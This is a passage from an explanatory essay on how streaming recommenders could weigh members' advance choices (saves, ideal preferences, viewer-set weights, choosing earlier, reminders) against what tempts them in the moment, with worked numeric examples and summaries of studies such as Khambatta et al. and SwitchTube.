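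A button for showing disinterest makes this easier, even if pressing it is slightly annoying. If the tempting title would hold her attention twice as long and pressing the button is a burden of 0.5 units, the threshold falls from 5 to 3.25. Shirali also lets a person's interests differ between sessions, so the nurse can count as one type of user after a night shift and another on a day off. This is a sensible way to handle moods, but the paper is purely theoretical.

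The large studies of real viewing use models that don't represent temptation separately. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), which uses Netflix data, lets tastes change with everything a member has watched so far. This model could capture a member who wants a comedy after a heavy drama, but it doesn't distinguish what she chooses from what she would have preferred to choose.

Aridor and colleagues treat a rise in total engagement as the key test of whether better recommendations serve users because, they argue, people play a new title only if they prefer it to doing something else. Their own model allows exceptions, since the bonus from a recommendation can lead a member to play a title she values less than going to bed.

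## Using advance choices in a recommender's objective

A streaming service can take its members' plans into account without a model of temptation. If it ranks titles by the chance that a member plays them, it could add a term for the chance that she saves them. It could also ask people what they would ideally watch and rank titles by their answers, or let each member decide how much her plans should count. Or it could keep the same ranking and change when she chooses, for example by asking on Monday what she would like to see on Friday.

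### How much a save should count

Suppose that when the home page shows a member a comedy, there is a 0.30 chance that she plays it and a 0.02 chance that she saves it for later. For a documentary, the chances are 0.05 and 0.20. A service that predicts only plays will put the comedy first. Now suppose it ranks titles by this score instead:

score = chance of a play + λ × chance of a save

Here λ is the number of plays that one save is worth, and is unrelated to the λC and λF of the temptation model. The documentary ranks first if 0.05 + 0.20λ > 0.30 + 0.02λ, which simplifies to 0.18λ > 0.25, or λ above about 1.39.

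Over 1,000 showings, the comedy would get 300 plays and 20 saves, and the documentary 50 plays and 200 saves. Replacing the comedy with the documentary loses 250 plays and gains 180 saves, or about 1.39 plays lost for each save gained. A designer can calculate this ratio from the logs but can't determine from them whether 180 saves are worth 250 plays.

The service could test several weights and keep the one that loses the fewest subscribers. That would make business sense, but it would make retention the objective, and retention is an imperfect measure of how well the service serves its members. A member may keep paying for a service that wastes her evenings, or cancel one she likes because she has lost her job.

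The right weight also depends on how easy it is to save a title. Suppose the service makes the save button bigger and every title's chance of being saved doubles, to 0.04 for the comedy and 0.40 for the documentary. The threshold for λ then falls from 1.39 to 0.69. With λ set to 1, the comedy would rank first before the redesign and the documentary would rank first after it, even with no change in viewers' tastes.

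A heavy weight on saves has a worse effect when members often save some titles but almost never play them. Suppose the service also offers the nine-hour *Shoah*, and 30% of the members who are shown it save it while 1% play it.

| | Chance of a play | Chance of a save | Score, λ = 0 | Score, λ = 1 | Score, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comedy | 0.30 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.34 |
| Documentary | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
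| *Shoah* | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 0.31 | 0.61 |

*Shoah* passes the shorter documentary at a λ of 0.4 and the comedy at about 1.04. The shorter documentary doesn't rank first at any weight, because *Shoah* is already ahead of both films by the time the shorter documentary overtakes the comedy. With a large enough catalogue, the first few rows could consist entirely of films that members admire and save but never watch.

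One way to justify a weight is to estimate how much satisfaction members get from the titles they eventually watch. Suppose the documentary gives 10 units and the comedy 8, like the two Spielberg films. Even if members went on to watch everything they saved, the comedy should still rank first, narrowly, because showing it would be worth 8 × 0.32 = 2.56 units and showing the documentary 10 × 0.25 = 2.5.

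The answer changes if members would otherwise spend the time on something worth 7 units. The documentary then adds 3 units and the comedy only 1, so the documentary should rank first as long as members watch more than about 26% of what they save. The designer can measure that percentage from the logs, but has to get the values of 10, 8 and 7 from another source.

*Human bias in algorithm design* (2023) suggests tuning algorithms from "wants" towards "shoulds" by observing behaviour over a longer period. For example, a service could count a save only if the member watches the title within three months. If members watched 30% of what they saved, the documentary's count would rise from 50 plays per 1,000 showings to 110, and the comedy's from 300 to 306. *Shoah* would no longer do well unless people watched it. But this rule also ignores every plan that a member failed to carry out, including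 any that failed because of present bias, which are the plans the service was trying to help with.

One could object that a service using any weight λ above zero is deciding what is good for people, but this objection is fairly weak because the score uses each member's own predicted saves, whether of documentaries or soap operas. The service still chooses λ, but it would also be making a choice if it set λ to zero.

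### Recommendations based on ideal preferences

A more direct approach is to ask people what they would like to want. Khambatta, Mariadassou and colleagues (2023), in *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off*, tested this with news articles. In their study, 898 people saw social media posts for 52 articles and rated how much they "actually" and "ideally" wanted to read each one. They also rated how likely they were to read each article straight away and how likely they were to add it to a reading list. The researchers then trained one model to predict actual preferences and another to predict ideal preferences. Both used a person's read-now and save-for-later ratings of 42 articles to predict her preferences among the other ten.

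In the main experiment, 6,488 new participants rated the 42 articles, and each received one recommendation from the remaining ten. The experimenters randomly assigned them to get the article the first model predicted they would actually most want to read, the one the second model predicted they would ideally most want to read, or a random one. The main comparison covers the 2,504 people in the first two groups for whom the models predicted different articles. Except for the first row and the dollar amounts, the results are averages on a seven-point scale.

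| | Actual-preference article | Ideal-preference article |
|---|---|---|
| Chose to read it | 52% | 40% |
| Enjoyed reading it | 4.02 | 3.52 |
| Expected to be better off for the recommendation | 3.37 | 4.06 |
| Felt better off after reading | 3.20 | 3.91 |
| Felt the time was well spent | 3.87 | 4.26 |
| Would use the service again | 3.30 | 3.48 |
| Would pay per month | $1.84 | $2.19 |

This looks very much like the want/should definition, because people enjoyed the articles less while reading them but benefited more afterwards. Everyone had to read the recommended article, whether or not they had chosen it, so the difference in enjoyment doesn't come from who chose to read. This result is the best evidence so far that a recommender can use something like advance choices to find should items for individual people, without anyone labelling the articles as highbrow.

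However, the "afterwards" ratings came only a few minutes later. Ratings of feeling better off were 0.69 points higher for the ideal-preference article before people read it and 0.71 points higher after. Perhaps people predicted the benefit very accurately. Or perhaps they were rating the kind of article both times, in which case reading about personal finance instead of a paternity scandal would count as a benefit even if they learned nothing. A follow-up a month later would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

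The save-for-later ratings were also hypothetical. Participants moved a slider but didn't save articles to a list where they might go unread. Both models used both kinds of rating, so the results don't show how much the save-for-later ratings contributed.

The actual-preference recommender may also have been a weak comparison. When Khambatta and colleagues checked the models on the training data, the articles chosen for actual preferences scored only 4 points out of 100 higher than the others on how much people actually wanted to read them, while the articles chosen for ideal preferences scored 15 points higher on the ideal scale. A large service with years of viewing data could probably find more tempting articles, which might widen the gaps in clicks and enjoyment.

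The experiment also makes the two kinds of preference look more opposed than they usually are, because the researchers picked the ten articles partly for the difference between people's actual and ideal ratings of them. Even so, the two models would have recommended the same article to about four in ten people.

For a company that sells advertising, a drop from 52% to 40% means losing nearly a quarter of its clicks. The amount people said they would pay rose by 19%, but it started low and nobody had to pay it. A subscription service charges its members the same fee whatever they play. Its risk is instead that they play less and then cancel, and a single article can't show whether they would.

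Other experiments give mixed evidence on how much engagement a company would lose. *Bonsai* (2025), which describes a system for building social media feeds from users' stated intentions, reports that Twitter users kept on a chronological feed for a long time received about 38% fewer impressions a day. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) tested five alternative rankings with 9,386 social media users and reports reduced polarization without a loss of engagement. Neither experiment was about wants and shoulds. Anwar and colleagues cite a more closely related experiment by Smitha Milli and her co-authors, in which Twitter users were more satisfied with political tweets selected by their stated preferences than with those selected for engagement.

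Asking people to reflect before choosing can lead them to a worse choice. Milkman and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment in which students could choose an impressionist print or a humorous poster. Half of them first had to think about why they liked or disliked each one, and these students were later less satisfied with their choice than the others. A service that makes members think hard about what they would ideally watch could likewise get answers that suit them less well.

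### Letting viewers set the balance

If the logs don't determine λ, each member could choose it. Khambatta and colleagues suggest letting people ask for more of some kinds of content and less of others, even if those requests contradict their clicks. *Bonsai* goes further and lets users describe the feed they want in ordinary language.

Some evidence suggests that people want this kind of control. In *How the Design of YouTube Influences User Sense of Agency*, Lukoff, Lyngs and colleagues (2021) asked 120 Americans who used YouTube for at least three hours a week to name three things in the mobile app that made them feel most in control of their time and three that made them feel least in control. Participants named recommendations most often, in 128 answers, and in 77% of these they said recommendations reduced their control. They said the same of autoplay in 87% of 32 answers. In all 39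 answers about playlists, which include YouTube's Watch Later list, they said playlists increased their control.

Better predictions might not solve this. In 53% of the answers about recommendations that matched their interests, users still said the recommendations reduced their control. Some people objected that the app treated a passing mood as a lasting interest. One sometimes just wanted cat videos, but added, "I do not want my entire screen to recommend cat videos." Another used the "Not interested" button to hide videos that were tempting but not educational, so YouTube presumably recorded a lack of interest in videos that did interest this person.

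The survey also shows a problem with treating saves as signs of interest. One person used Watch Later to avoid feeling pressured into watching a recommended video straight away, and another used it after spending too long on YouTube for the day. For these users, saving a video was partly a way of declining to watch it. A recommender with a high λ would show them more videos like the ones they saved.

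Lukoff and colleagues then invited 13 YouTube users in Seattle to sketch changes to the app and compare prototypes. The participants wanted few or no recommendations and a prominent search bar when they had a specific aim, such as cooking a recipe, but were happy to let YouTube choose when they only wanted to relax. One said that without recommendations they would spend more time searching. A single setting for each member would therefore be wrong much of the time, however carefully the member chose it.

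Some of the same researchers later built an app that let people change the setting whenever they liked. For *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) recruited 46 Americans who were trying to change how they used YouTube or planned to start trying within a month. Each used three versions of the app for a week. "Explore" opened with recommendations and played related videos automatically. "Focus" opened with a search bar, had no autoplay and hid recommendations unless the user turned them on. "Switch" let people move between the two.

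| Median | Explore | Focus | Switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes in the week | 117 | 145 | 107 |
| Videos started | 16.5 | 11 | 11 |
| Feeling of control (1–7) | 4.1 | 5.0 | 5.4 |
| Satisfaction (1–7) | 4.2 | 4.8 | 5.3 |
| Support for personal goals (1–7) | 4.3 | 4.8 | 5.3 |

People spent more time in Focus than in Explore and rated it higher on all three scales, which is encouraging for a company worried about revenue. Many searched for a particular video in Focus and then switched to Explore to see related videos, so they chose what they had intended to watch before turning to recommendations.

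But Explore was a poor imitation of YouTube. Its home page showed everyone the same popular videos, and the researchers added "viral" to people's searches to make the results more distracting. With personal recommendations, people might have spent longer in Explore and enjoyed it more. Switch always came last, so its higher ratings might partly reflect practice. The participants had reported spending a median of 87 minutes a day in YouTube's own mobile app, and the study didn't measure whether this changed.

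A service that offered such a switch would still have to choose its default setting. In the 2021 survey, most people seemed unaware of YouTube's existing settings for recommendations or thought them inadequate. If most Netflix members never moved a slider between "what I play" and "what I save", the default would set λ for most of them.

It also matters when a member moves the slider. She might set it towards her watchlist on Sunday afternoon and move it back on Friday night. Her setting would then reproduce the conflict between her advance choices and her choices on the night instead of resolving it, although she would at least be making the decision herself.

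### Choosing earlier

A service can also change what people choose by changing when it asks. Rogers and Bazerman (2008), in *Future lock-in*, found that people support worthy but unwelcome policies more when the policies start later, and that the same pattern holds for choices about donations and self-improvement. The four experiments had more than 900 participants in total, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review's *Help People Do the Right Thing*. In the policy experiment quoted in Overcoming Bias' *Beware Commitment*, researchers told half the participants that a programme would begin in, for example, two years, and the other half that it would begin as soon as possible.

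Milkman and colleagues describe an experiment in which all the participants read about the same policy, which would raise the price of petrol in two years and which they would vote on in a few months. Some read a text that emphasised the date of the price rise, and others read one that emphasised the date of the vote. The first group supported the policy more. By analogy, a service might get more serious choices by asking "What would you like to watch next Friday?", which emphasises the viewing date, than by offering a button marked "Save".

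Rogers, Milkman and Bazerman found similar evidence in a year of orders from a North American online grocer. The same customers generally bought a larger share of extreme should groceries, and a smaller share of extreme want groceries, when they ordered further ahead of delivery. Some of this difference could come from ordering for different occasions, since a person who needs food within a day may be planning a party.

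Groceries ordered in advance arrive without a second decision, and a petrol tax takes effect whether or not people still support it. But a member who picks a documentary for Friday has to choose it again that night from the whole catalogue. Asking earlier may therefore just lengthen watchlists unless the early choice still has some effect when Friday comes.

Offering people a separate option to start later may also reduce how many start now. Reiff, Dai and colleagues (2023) note that earlier studies, including Rogers and Bazerman's, offered only one option, either now or later, and argue that the effects of committing in advance are more nuanced than those studies suggest. A film page usually has both a play button and a save button. Someone who would have watched a documentary tonight might save it, feel she has done her duty and put on a comedy instead.

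The strictest option is to make the plan binding. On Monday the member would choose a film for Friday, and on Friday the service would offer her nothing else. Some people accept restrictions like this when the stakes are high. Milkman and colleagues report an experiment with a bank in the Philippines in which 28% of clients chose a savings account that paid no extra interest and didn't let them withdraw money until they reached a date or an amount they had set. Over a year, the people who received the offer saved 81% more than those who didn't. Choosing a film matters much less, and a member who no longer wants the one she planned can usually watch something else on another service.

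A weaker commitment might work better. On an ordinary Friday, the present-biased viewer values *Jurassic Park* at 7 and *Schindler's List* at 6.5. If the app opened with *Schindler's List* ready to play, and the inconvenience of reaching the rest of the catalogue were equivalent to losing 1 unit, she would keep to her plan and gain 2 units in total. On an exhausting Friday, when *Schindler's List* gives her only 1 unit during the film and 4 afterwards, she values it at 3. She would still switch to *Jurassic Park*, which is the better film for that evening. She would lose 1 unit to the inconvenience, compared with 3 under a binding plan.

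Finding the right level of difficulty for an obstacle would take some trial and error. In their review of tools for limiting screen time, Lukoff and colleagues report that stricter tools generally reduce use more but can frustrate people into abandoning them. Users of one tool, HabitLab, tended to start with difficult restrictions and gradually switch to easier ones, while still hoping to return to the difficult ones.

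People already make small plans of this kind. In the 2021 survey, some respondents queued a few videos in advance to limit what they watched in one session, and described the end of the playlist as a good place to stop. Lukoff and colleagues call this microplanning. A film service could support it by letting a member line up an evening's viewing and by turning off autoplay after the last title. The service would probably lose some viewing hours, mostly late in the evening.

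Milkman and colleagues argue that future lock-in isn't paternalistic because it affects only people who already feel a conflict. Consistent with this, Rogers and Bazerman found that delay didn't change support for a policy that people didn't generally see as a should option. The argument works well for a member who asks for help with her Friday plans. It works less well if the service chooses when to ask everyone, because the service then also decides which of their preferences will count.

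Reminders of saved titles interfere least. If a member has forgotten that she saved *Schindler's List*, a reminder tells her something relevant, and she can ignore it. It should come when she might be able to watch the film, so the nurse would want hers on a day off, not at eight in the morning after a shift. Lukoff and colleagues suggest tying a playlist to a place, for example by showing a guitar teacher song tutorials near the studio. A reminder could also ask whether she still wants to see the film. If she says no, the service can remove the title and stop treating the old save as a current plan.

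Even a mild reminder can affect more than the film it mentions, because the recommender learns from what people do next. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) reports a large randomised experiment in which a platform ran a temporary campaign meant to promote social good. The recommender adapted to how users responded, and the platform became more engaging even after the campaign ended. If reminders lead members to play more documentaries, the recommender may start to show them documentaries on evenings when they don't want to see one. It may also just get better at keeping them watching.

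A trial of reminders would therefore have to run for months and measure more than the number of saved titles that members open. *Designing Recommendation Exposure and Favorite Lists* (2026) studied a platform for short-term jobs. Within a month, a new algorithm had clearly shifted recommendations towards active job listings, but the researchers couldn't detect any increase in the share of those jobs that were filled. A film service could likewise remind everyone who had saved *Schindler's List* about it and find that they still watched something else.
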